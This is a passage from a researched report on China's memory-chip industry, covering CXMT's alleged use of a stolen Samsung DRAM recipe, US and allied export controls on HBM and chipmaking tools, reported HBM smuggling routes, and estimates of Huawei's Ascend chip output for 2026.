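Other parts of the story are still allegations. Prosecutors describe a written plan called Project Hefei, named after CXMT's home city. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* gives the alleged timetable, under which CXMT would obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and start 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018. Investigators say that Park copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages before he left Samsung. Prosecutors told the court that CXMT's recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after it hired a specialist in ion implantation, which changes silicon's electrical properties.

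Most of the other defendants deny knowing that anyone had brought the recipe in illegally. They say former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. Jeon made a similar argument at his first trial but then told the appeal court that nobody could reproduce such a recipe from memory.

Jeon's new testimony is damaging to CXMT, but it is partly inference. He said he was completely certain that the recipe was Samsung's because CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once in 2018, which he thought no company would do with an unproven recipe. He also said he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process itself, and he was asking for a shorter sentence at the time. Photographs of Samsung's recipe, which investigators found on a server while looking into a different leak, are stronger evidence.

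A leaked recipe would have saved CXMT a lot of trial and error, but according to 채, the company did not mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM until 2023, five years after the target in the alleged plan. The recipe is also for a process several generations old, so it cannot by itself explain how CXMT later reached processes comparable to 1z and 1a. It contains nothing about stacking dies.

서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, a Korean appeal court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who took trade secrets to join a Chinese competitor. The secrets concerned image sensors (the chips in cameras), and some of the material covered hybrid bonding. The case did not involve CXMT.

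### Designs that need less EUV

CXMT could also try to fit more cells on a wafer without printing finer lines. One way is to stand each transistor upright and put the capacitor on top of it. Engineers measure the area of a cell in units of F², where F is the smallest feature that the process can print. A current DRAM cell takes up 6F², and the upright version takes up 4F². At the same F, the wafer could hold 50% more cells:

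6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

CXMT claims to have gained as much from its latest process change. The wires in such a chip run closer together in one direction, so the design still needs repeated DUV patterning or EUV. Samsung is also developing a chip of this kind, and ZDNet Korea described the project in October 2026 as part of Samsung's response to CXMT.

3D DRAM would reduce the need for fine printing much more. It would have many layers of cells on a single die, as NAND flash already does. The factory would deposit the layers one after another and then etch holes through all of them together, so it could add capacity by adding layers. HBM also has layers of memory, but each layer is a complete die that the factory makes separately and then bonds to the others.

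Stacking cells in layers is harder for DRAM than for flash because every DRAM cell needs a capacitor, which has to lie on its side and takes up a lot of space. If a cell on its side covered 30 times the area of a normal one, a chip would need 30 layers to match today's density and 60 to double it. DRAM transistors also have to leak very little, which requires nearly perfect silicon crystal in every layer, while flash works with lower-quality silicon.

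3D DRAM would shift the difficulty from lithography to etching and deposition, where Zakaria considers Chinese equipment makers much closer to the leaders. But in 2025 they met only about 15% of China's needs for advanced etching and 5–10% for deposition. Samsung and SK Hynix could also adopt 3D DRAM, and they would have better equipment. The change would help China most if the Korean firms' advantage in EUV stopped mattering before they had built up an advantage in etching.

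Some alternatives do without conventional DRAM. High-bandwidth flash would stack NAND dies beside the processor, which could suit model weights because the processor reads them constantly but rarely changes them. Ferroelectric memory stores data in the electrical orientation of a crystal. SemiAnalysis described a version from Micron that was denser than any DRAM of its time, with performance within a factor of ten of DRAM's. Zakaria listed both technologies among China's possible ways around HBM but considered neither close to adoption in 2025.

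## How do export controls affect the gap?

The United States has separate restrictions on selling HBM to China and on selling the tools for making it. Only the tool restrictions limit how much Chinese factories can produce, which is what the "70 times" figure compares. The ban on HBM sales leaves Chinese AI chips short of memory, but it may help CXMT, because Chinese chip designers who can't buy from Samsung or SK Hynix have to look for a domestic supplier.

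Both sets of rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Most of the rules require a company to apply for a license before it ships, rather than banning the shipment outright. BIS announces in advance which applications it will normally refuse.

### The ban on HBM sales

Before December 2024, the American controls on AI chips did not cover HBM sold on its own. That changed with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which BIS issued on December 2, 2024. The rule covers any memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s for each square millimetre of its area:

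bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

BIS found that every HBM stack then in production exceeded its bandwidth density limit of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. An HBM2E stack with 461 GB/s would be under the limit only if it covered more than 230 square millimetres. Ordinary memory is far below the limit. LPDDR5X with 64 data wires delivers 85 GB/s, so it would need a license only if it covered less than 43 square millimetres. BIS chose density over bandwidth alone because a chip designer could otherwise avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

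The ban covers every customer in China and any customer elsewhere owned by a company headquartered in China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Samsung and SK Hynix have to comply even though they are Korean, because the United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology or tools. BIS normally refuses licenses for Chinese buyers but grants them for foreign-owned businesses in China.

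American and allied companies can still ship slower HBM, below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, to packaging plants in China without a license. If the plant is Chinese-owned, the finished chips have to come back to the shipper, which counts the stacks inside them. If more than 1% of the stacks are missing without explanation, the shipper must report it within 60 days.

HBM inside a finished AI chip falls under the rules for that chip, not the HBM rule. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case. Each H200 contains 141 GB of HBM, about as much as six 24 GB stacks from CXMT. Companies had until December 31, 2024, to comply with the HBM rule, and Chinese firms used the time to stockpile.

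### The restrictions on tools

The tool controls are older, introduced in October 2022 by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They require suppliers to get a license to equip a Chinese plant that makes "advanced" chips. For memory, the bureau's guidance defined these as DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between neighboring lines on the chip) of 18 nanometres or less and NAND flash with 128 layers or more. Americans also need a license to help such a plant with its production, even if they ship nothing.

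CXMT and YMTC are now both well past these limits. CXMT's 1z-class process is finer than 18 nanometres, and YMTC makes flash with 267 layers.

BIS has since rewritten the definition of advanced DRAM twice. A chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of the criteria in force.

| Criterion | October 2022 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | Dropped | Dropped |
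| Area of one memory cell | None | Below 0.0019 µm² | Below 0.0026 µm² |
| Gigabits per mm² | None | Above 0.288 | Above 0.20 |
| Vertical connections per die | None | None | More than 3,000 |

BIS stopped defining advanced DRAM by half-pitch because a manufacturer could pack cells together more tightly, or stack dies, without printing finer lines. It took the December numbers from an industry roadmap, which turned out to describe a theoretical chip. Real 18-nanometre DRAM is less dense, so some plants that BIS had meant to cover fell outside the definition. BIS corrected the numbers six weeks later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A 16-gigabit chip now counts as advanced if it covers less than 80 square millimetres, up from 56 in the December version.

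HBM stacks are almost certain to fall under the export controls. A stack of eight 24-gigabit dies holds 192 gigabits, so it would have to cover at least 960 square millimetres to stay within the density limit. The criterion for vertical connections also covers HBM dies made on an old process.

The December 2024 rule extended the controls to tools from other countries. BIS presumes that any chip in a machine was made with an American tool, so it claims jurisdiction over practically every modern machine. At first this applied to shipments to 16 Chinese companies. In January 2025 BIS extended it to any Chinese plant that makes advanced logic or DRAM, whether or not its owner is blacklisted. The rule therefore covers CXMT's plants but not NAND plants.

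Some of the tools on the list are specific to DRAM. They include machines that etch capacitor holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep, and machines that line such holes with insulation. BIS has also restricted tools for lining holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, which only 3D DRAM would need. Suppliers also need a license to send listed parts to Chinese companies that want to build their own chipmaking tools.

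### Dutch and Japanese rules

The United States cannot restrict chipmaking tools on its own, because ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with American firms in etching and deposition. In June 2023 the Netherlands moved to require export licenses for more of ASML's machines, including advanced immersion DUV machines, the most precise kind of DUV. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment the following month.

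The Netherlands and Japan are largely exempt from the American rules on foreign-made tools in return for running their own export controls. Grunewald and Akula point out in AI Frontiers that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older immersion DUV machines, which Chinese factories can use for multiple patterning. The Japanese government also lacks the broad power the American government has to restrict sales to a particular company, so it could not easily single out CXMT.

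Lithography and etching machines also need regular servicing from their makers. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes how the United States bet that Chinese yields would collapse without foreign servicing and pushed its allies to restrict it. Grunewald and Akula were still calling for a Dutch ban on servicing in February 2026, so the bet has never been fully tested.

### Which stacking tools can China still buy?

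Epoch AI lists the tools for stacking dies and whether US export controls cover them. Most of them are outside the controls.

| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no |
| Lining and filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions |
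| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic, KLA and others | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group and others | No |
| Hybrid bonding of whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Hybrid bonding of single dies | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The December 2024 rule covers machines that etch holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. An HBM via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep just meets that ratio. CXMT can't easily buy such a machine from Lam, but it can buy one from Tokyo Electron.

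Epoch AI lists controls on all the main suppliers for only one step, filling the holes with copper. Grinding is mostly unrestricted because the leading machines are Japanese. But the rule also covers the etching tools that expose the copper by removing the last of the silicon after grinding, so a factory that buys a Japanese grinder still needs a restricted etching tool or a Chinese substitute.

CXMT can buy equipment for cutting, temporary bonding and hybrid bonding from Europe or Japan. Its current HBM uses solder, which requires a different kind of bonder that isn't in Epoch AI's table. The December 2024 rule added export controls on tools for etching, deposition, lithography, annealing and cleaning, but not on bonders.

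Epoch AI's "No" for inspection refers to checks on the bonds. The same rule does cover machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less on patterned wafers, and some that measure how well the layers of a circuit line up. A factory would use these machines on the DRAM dies before stacking them.

American suppliers also face a restriction based on where a tool will be used. Bonders are not on the list, but Applied Materials still needs a license if it knows that one will go into a plant that makes advanced DRAM. BIS presumes that physically connected buildings are one plant, so a customer can't avoid the rule by putting the bonder in a connected building. Besi, a Dutch supplier, is less restricted.

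Chinese firms seem to be using that freedom. China's share of Besi's revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, and the buyers may want the machines for logic chips as well as memory. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that Naura has 30% of China's market for etching tools and now offers etching, deposition and cleaning machines for HBM.

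### CXMT and YMTC on American lists

Two American lists are easy to confuse. Suppliers need a hard-to-get license to sell American goods to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (the Section 1260H list) mainly limits what the Pentagon itself may buy.

| | Entity List | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Added December 2022 | On the June 2026 list |
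| CXMT | Not on it as of February 2026 | Added January 2025, still on it in June 2026 |

In May 2025, BIS was reportedly considering adding CXMT to the Entity List. Grunewald and Akula think BIS shelved the idea to protect trade talks with China. The separate Affiliates Rule would have extended the Entity List to listed companies' majority-owned subsidiaries, making it harder for listed firms to buy through affiliates. BIS suspended that rule for one year in November 2025, also as part of the trade talks.

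In February 2026 the Pentagon published an update to its list of Chinese military companies that dropped both CXMT and YMTC, then withdrew the update within an hour. Kuo (2026), in *Weekly news roundup*, connects the withdrawal to a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for April, and notes that removal from the list would not have eased the export controls. Both companies were on the list the Pentagon issued in June, according to TechNews' *美更新中國軍工企業清單！長鑫、長江、中際旭創入列* (2026).

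CXMT sued the Pentagon on August 28 to get off its list of Chinese military companies (AsiaOne, *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026). The Pentagon first listed the company in January 2025 (Evertiq, *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation*, 2026). Winning would help CXMT's reputation with foreign customers but would not get it any more chipmaking tools.

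### Licenses for the Korean plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix need American tools for their plants in Xi'an, Dalian and Wuxi. Until December 31, 2025, they had "validated end-user" status, a standing approval that let suppliers ship to these plants without a separate license each time. The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it would end this status. It planned to grant licenses for what the plants needed to keep running, but not for expanding them or upgrading their technology. It then approved shipments for 2026 under annual licenses.

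SK Hynix is nevertheless equipping a second factory in Dalian, and Samsung has been converting its Xi'an factory to newer flash memory. Either the annual licenses allowed more than the announcement indicated, or the companies relied on tools they already had or bought elsewhere.

A stricter policy on these plants would narrow the gap between Korean and Chinese producers, because the plants belong to Korean companies and refusing them tools would reduce Korean output. YMTC might also pick up some of their customers.

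### The gaps that Grunewald and Akula want to close

Grunewald and Akula argue that the controls are sound in principle but that gaps in them have let CXMT keep building an HBM industry. They object to the exemptions for allies, the lack of controls on hybrid bonding, and the timing. The US government signaled for nine months that HBM controls were coming, and Chinese firms bought both memory and chipmaking tools during that time. They cite an analysis that found CXMT probably had enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

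They also criticize the decision to leave CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024, when BIS added 140 other companies. They attribute that decision to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China.

Their main proposals are:

- Put CXMT on the Entity List, along with packaging companies that work with Huawei.
- Restrict tools for hybrid bonding, for measuring alignment and for cutting dies with plasma.
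- Press the Netherlands to stop servicing ASML's machines in China and possibly to stop selling the remaining immersion models.
- Persuade Japan to match the American rules, or revoke its exemption as a last resort.
- Issue new controls with as little warning as possible, even if allies have not all agreed.
- Reward whistleblowers who report smuggling, and raise BIS's budget by 60% to $303 million.

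Adding CXMT to the US Entity List would probably matter less than the proposal's prominence suggests. Suppliers already need licenses to equip its advanced DRAM plants, and Tokyo Electron would keep its exemption unless Japan or the United States changed the rules. A listing would still extend the license requirement to CXMT's other sites, and American suppliers could no longer avoid the requirement by saying they didn't know what a particular plant made.

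Moving faster than allies is also risky, because the controls on Dutch and Japanese tools depend on those governments' cooperation. If Washington surprises or overrides them, they may be less willing to restrict servicing, a measure only they can enforce well.

### Do the controls work?

Epoch AI concludes that export controls have made progress far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei without stopping it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) takes the opposing view, arguing that the controls push China to develop its own tools and buy from third countries, which weakens American technology leadership. A similar argument about HBM is that the sales ban gives CXMT a protected market.

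The sales ban has hurt buyers. Chinese designers now pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM through unofficial channels, and Huawei had to design a version of its newest chip around slower memory.

It is harder to show that the tool controls have held back production. CXMT passed the October 2022 rule's 18-nanometre limit in 2023 and has since moved to processes comparable to 1z and 1a. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM*, written when CXMT had just begun making HBM2 in volume, predicted that CXMT would need six to eight years to reach the best HBM of the time, and longer if the tool controls worked. By late 2026, well ahead of that forecast, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, though with a poor yield.

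If CXMT did buy enough tools to last through 2026 or 2027, low yield and inexperience explain its small HBM output in 2026 better than a shortage of tools does. The controls may have contributed to both, because American engineers have needed a license to help CXMT since 2022, but nobody has measured the effect. The lack of EUV hasn't held back HBM3E, which doesn't need it.

The same stockpile weakens the case that the controls have failed. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's capacity to grow by about a third during 2026, but CXMT could do that with machines it had already bought from ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Its growth is therefore poor evidence that it could keep expanding without foreign suppliers once the stockpile runs out.

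In 2025, three years after the first tool controls, Chinese suppliers still met only a small part of the country's needs for advanced etching and deposition tools, too little to replace foreign tools soon. Critics of the controls can nevertheless point to progress by Chinese toolmakers. Zakaria found that they already made etching machines that exceed the limits in the American rules, including Naura models for capacitor holes. Besi's growing sales in China fit the prediction that Chinese firms would turn to third countries, although these firms may also be buying bonders early in case new controls arrive.

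China's desire for self-sufficiency in chips also predates the controls, though they may have strengthened it. The government began its chip drive more than a decade ago, and CXMT was ordering DRAM equipment on a large scale in 2018.

Protection from foreign competition has so far helped CXMT much less than its years of making ordinary DRAM. Samsung and SK Hynix can still sell ordinary DRAM freely in China, yet CXMT has about 9% of the world market for it. In HBM, where the export ban keeps its strongest rivals out of China, CXMT's share is close to zero. The ban has probably made Chinese chip designers more willing to try CXMT's first HBM3E.

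### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon tighten the controls. In November 2025, Chris McGuire, who had worked on export controls at the White House, urged a House subcommittee to strengthen the rules on chipmaking tools (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). Of the bills before Congress, the MATCH Act would strengthen these rules the most, by extending American equipment controls to European companies such as ASML.

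In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill. The article's keywords name the MATCH Act and two AI chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. In October, the House and Senate still had separate versions of the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares them.

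According to Faisal, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, and he gave it on December 3. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the other two are the ones from July, the package also includes the MATCH Act. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

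European governments are trying to stop or soften the MATCH Act. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch objections at a meeting of trade ministers on November 30. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other, and that Europe's own controls had no leaks. Germany also objects because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply key parts for ASML's machines. Without the MATCH Act or new Dutch and Japanese rules, CXMT could keep buying older immersion DUV machines and most of the tools for stacking memory.

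## How does the memory gap limit China's output of AI chips?

Chinese chip designers run short of HBM before anything else, so HBM supply limits how many of their best AI chips they can finish. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 but that only 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM. The others will use slower memory or HBM from abroad. Together, the 1.5 million chips will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year.

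### The scarcest part sets the output

Huawei's output of AI chips depends on whichever input is scarcest:

finished chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages that factories can assemble)

Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. With 10 million logic dies and 2 million stacks, Huawei could finish 250,000 chips and would have 9.5 million logic dies left over. Memory would limit its output, and another million stacks would add 125,000 chips.

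These numbers are close to a September 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues. They expected enough logic dies in 2026 for more than 5 million 910Cs, but only enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000. They thought the shortage had already begun in 2025, when Huawei had the logic for almost 1.2 million Ascend chips and the memory for about 800,000.

Huawei got its logic dies from TSMC and SMIC. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it, in breach of export controls, and Patel and colleagues expected this stock to last until about the middle of 2026. They estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025.

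In trade talks, Chinese officials reportedly asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC. This suggests that Beijing considered memory the tightest constraint, although it may have asked for what it thought it could get.

CFR is less sure that logic chips are plentiful. By its measure, the Ascend 950, Huawei's new chip for 2026, has less computing power than the 910C, possibly a sign that SMIC is struggling. Epoch AI similarly suggests that Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400, probably because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

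SMIC's yield has therefore probably made each chip weaker, but it's unlikely to limit the number of chips. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. Even if only 28 worked, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 6,400 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. The rest is more than enough for the phone processors and other companies' AI chips that SMIC also has to make.

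In October 2026, Reuters' sources said Chinese chip designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Cambricon's latest sales had also missed expectations as its supply of chips tightened.

### The foreign stockpile

Huawei relied on foreign memory in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the roughly 13 million HBM stacks that China acquired, including 7 million in the month between the HBM rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to win orders for Western AI chips.

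Most of these stacks were HBM2E, with eight dies and 16 GB each. At eight stacks per chip, 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates how many were left at the start of 2026 by assuming that Huawei got 80% of them and that 80% of its packages worked. The older Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so the calculation is:

Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks

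Chips the rest could supply: 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile, which nobody outside China knows. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks, it had enough left for 150,000 chips, and if it got 90%, enough for 410,000.

Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025 and saved some of the stockpile. That brings its estimate for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs, after which the stockpile would be gone. Patel and colleagues had expected it to run out by the end of 2025.

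### Smuggling

The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the model, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It is based on the published revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which some analysts suspect of moving restricted HBM into China. Epoch AI treats revenue above the normal level as sales of smuggled memory at $15 per gigabyte, and assumes Huawei gets 80% of that memory. Patel and colleagues, who had drawn attention to the two companies, believed in September 2025 that this trade had stopped, because revenue had returned to normal.

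Smugglers still use a similar trick, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. American rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a smuggler whose company designs processors too weak for any data center to want. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors.

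Couriers carry the chip packages into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops heat each package until the solder softens, lift off the memory stacks and throw the processor away. Many of the stacks crack or warp in the process.

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Epoch AI's figure of $15 per gigabyte works out to $360 for a 24 GB stack, which is in line with the old price but far below the new one. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with HBM, would now cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes the whole chip sells for about $20,000.

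The Information reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM and has told some that its next flagship will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. These reports rely heavily on anonymous dealers and give no shipment volumes, so they cannot confirm or refute Epoch AI's estimate. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

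### Why the Ascend 950 comes in two versions

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage. Both versions have the same logic dies, but only the 950DT has HBM.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Eight HBM stacks, 128 GB | Probably similar to LPDDR, 128 GB | Four HBM stacks, 96 or 144 GB |
| Bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Computing power (H100 = 1) | About 0.8 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
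| Mass production | 2025 | From the first quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |

An operator can pair the two versions, with a 950PR handling prefill and passing its key-value cache to a 950DT for decode. Huawei can therefore save its HBM for decode, which needs it most.

Huawei has not said exactly what memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI infers that it isn't ordinary HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for ordinary HBM. The timing is also consistent with LPDDR, which CXMT was already making in large quantities in early 2026. CXMT may also have designed a special kind of DRAM for Huawei.

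Huawei can make far more Ascend chips in 2026 than its HBM supply would otherwise allow because it uses a separate chip with LPDDR for prefill. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models. Their objection still applies to decode, but they did not consider a separate prefill chip.

The 950DT also needs only half as many HBM stacks as the 910C, so two million stacks would be enough for 500,000 950DTs or 250,000 910Cs. Computing power per stack rises by only about 28%, because each 950DT has less computing power than a 910C.

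Because the 950DT uses only four stacks, each must deliver 1 TB/s for the chip to reach 4 TB/s. That is near the top of the likely range for CXMT's HBM3E. Huawei can't use its old stock of Samsung HBM2E, because four of those stacks would provide at most 1.8 TB/s and only 64 GB. The 96 GB version of the chip suits CXMT better than the 144 GB version because it needs stacks of eight dies rather than twelve.

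### Where the 1.5 million chips come from

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output separately for each source of memory. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning each chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by that of Nvidia's H100. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures for each chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
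| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 million TB/s |
| 910C | Stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 1.4 million TB/s |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | 1.0 million TB/s |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 million TB/s |
| All | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.9 million TB/s |

Two-thirds of the chips with HBM depend on foreign memory. The 910Cs make up less than 30% of all the chips but provide almost 40% of the computing power. Huawei will have trouble replacing them when the stockpile is gone.

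By the same estimate, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Together they amount to 23 million H100-equivalents, so the average Nvidia chip has almost seven times the computing power of the average Ascend. The total computing power of Huawei's chips is 3.8% of Nvidia's, and the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%.

The 1.5 million total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Half of it, the 750,000 950PR chips, is based on Huawei's plans as reported by Tom's Hardware, so the estimate would fall if Huawei fell short of them.

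### The gap with Chinese HBM alone

The comparison looks much worse for Huawei if it counts only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. These are the chips that Huawei could keep making without a stockpile or smugglers, apart from the 950PR. Epoch AI splits the resulting gap into two parts. The first is the amount of HBM that ends up in working chips, of which Nvidia has 73 times as much. The second is the computing power that each company pairs with a gigabyte of HBM, where Nvidia's figure is 2.7 times Huawei's:

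73 × 2.7 = 197

Nvidia's output of computing power is nearly 200 times what Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM. This gap comes mostly from the amount of memory and much less from chip design.

Bandwidth gives a different second factor. The 96 GB version of the 950DT delivers as much bandwidth as the 144 GB version, so it has a lot of bandwidth for each gigabyte. Nvidia's average in 2026 is 0.96 times as high:

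73 × 0.96 = 70

Epoch AI's figure is 71, presumably because it multiplied before rounding. For decode, where bandwidth determines speed, a ratio of about 70 describes Huawei's position better than a ratio of 200.

The ratio of 73 is close to the newspaper's 70 by coincidence. Huawei's 240,000 chips contain about 23 million GB of HBM, less than half of the 53 million GB in Fist's calculation. Nvidia's chips contain about 1.7 billion GB, also less than half of the world total Fist used, so the two ratios are almost the same.

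### Is 240,000 still plausible?

The estimate of 240,000 depends on several assumptions:

- CXMT raises the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, as SemiAnalysis forecast.
- A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend chip.
- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, and other Chinese designers share the rest.
- XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and Huawei gets all of it.
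- Some of the memory fails during manufacturing, stacking and final assembly.

Timing greatly lowers the estimate. CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December, and any wafer started after July is too late for a chip finished in 2026. If CXMT started 30,000 wafers every month and there were no delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, the estimate would be four times as high, at 960,000 chips.

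Chip output is proportional to yield, so the 20–30% yield that Reuters reported for CXMT's HBM3E in October would change Epoch AI's estimate much only if Epoch AI had assumed a very different yield. A rough calculation suggests that it did not. The timing in Epoch AI's model allows for the equivalent of 90,000 wafers in the year. At about 500 HBM dies per wafer, that is enough for 5.6 million eight-die stacks with no losses.

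Huawei's 240,000 chips contain 960,000 stacks, and Huawei would need 1.2 million if a fifth of its packages failed. Given how the model divides the supply, CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million working stacks:

1.4 ÷ 5.6 = 25%

That is in the middle of the reported range. At a yield of 20%, the estimate would fall to about 190,000 chips, and at 30% it would rise to 290,000.

CXMT's late start is a bigger problem for the estimate. It began trial production of HBM3E in August, and with a five-month delay those wafers would become finished chips in January 2027. Chips finished in 2026 would have to use HBM that CXMT started making before August, but it doesn't seem to have made HBM3 in volume either. The figure of 240,000 is therefore probably much too high, unless Huawei has a large Chinese supplier that nobody has identified. Downing found that Huawei ships HBM without naming its source,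 so such a supplier could exist.

Huawei has certainly made some 950DTs. A cloud service based on the Ascend 950 was due to open in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first data center built on the 950DT began running in November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts its cost at 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. At $20,000 per chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips, with nothing left for buildings or networks. Trial production or smuggled memory could supply a project of that size.

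A lower figure for Chinese HBM would hardly change Huawei's total, because without any Chinese HBM, Huawei would still make 1.26 million chips worth about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output. But the ratios for Chinese HBM alone would change a lot: if it supplied 60,000 chips instead of 240,000, Nvidia would have almost 300 times as much usable HBM and nearly 800 times as much computing power.

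### How other estimates compare

Published estimates for 2026 range from 240,000 chips to 2 million, largely because they count different things.

| Source | Chips in 2026 | What the estimate covers | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | Huawei 910Cs with CXMT's HBM | Not given |
| CFR, December 2025 | 1 million | All Huawei AI chips, middle case | Under 3% |
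| CFR, December 2025 | 2 million | All Huawei AI chips, aggressive case | About 4% |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | 600,000 | Chips from any designer with Chinese HBM | Not given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 240,000 | Huawei 950DTs with Chinese HBM | About 0.5% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | All Huawei AI chips | Under 4% |

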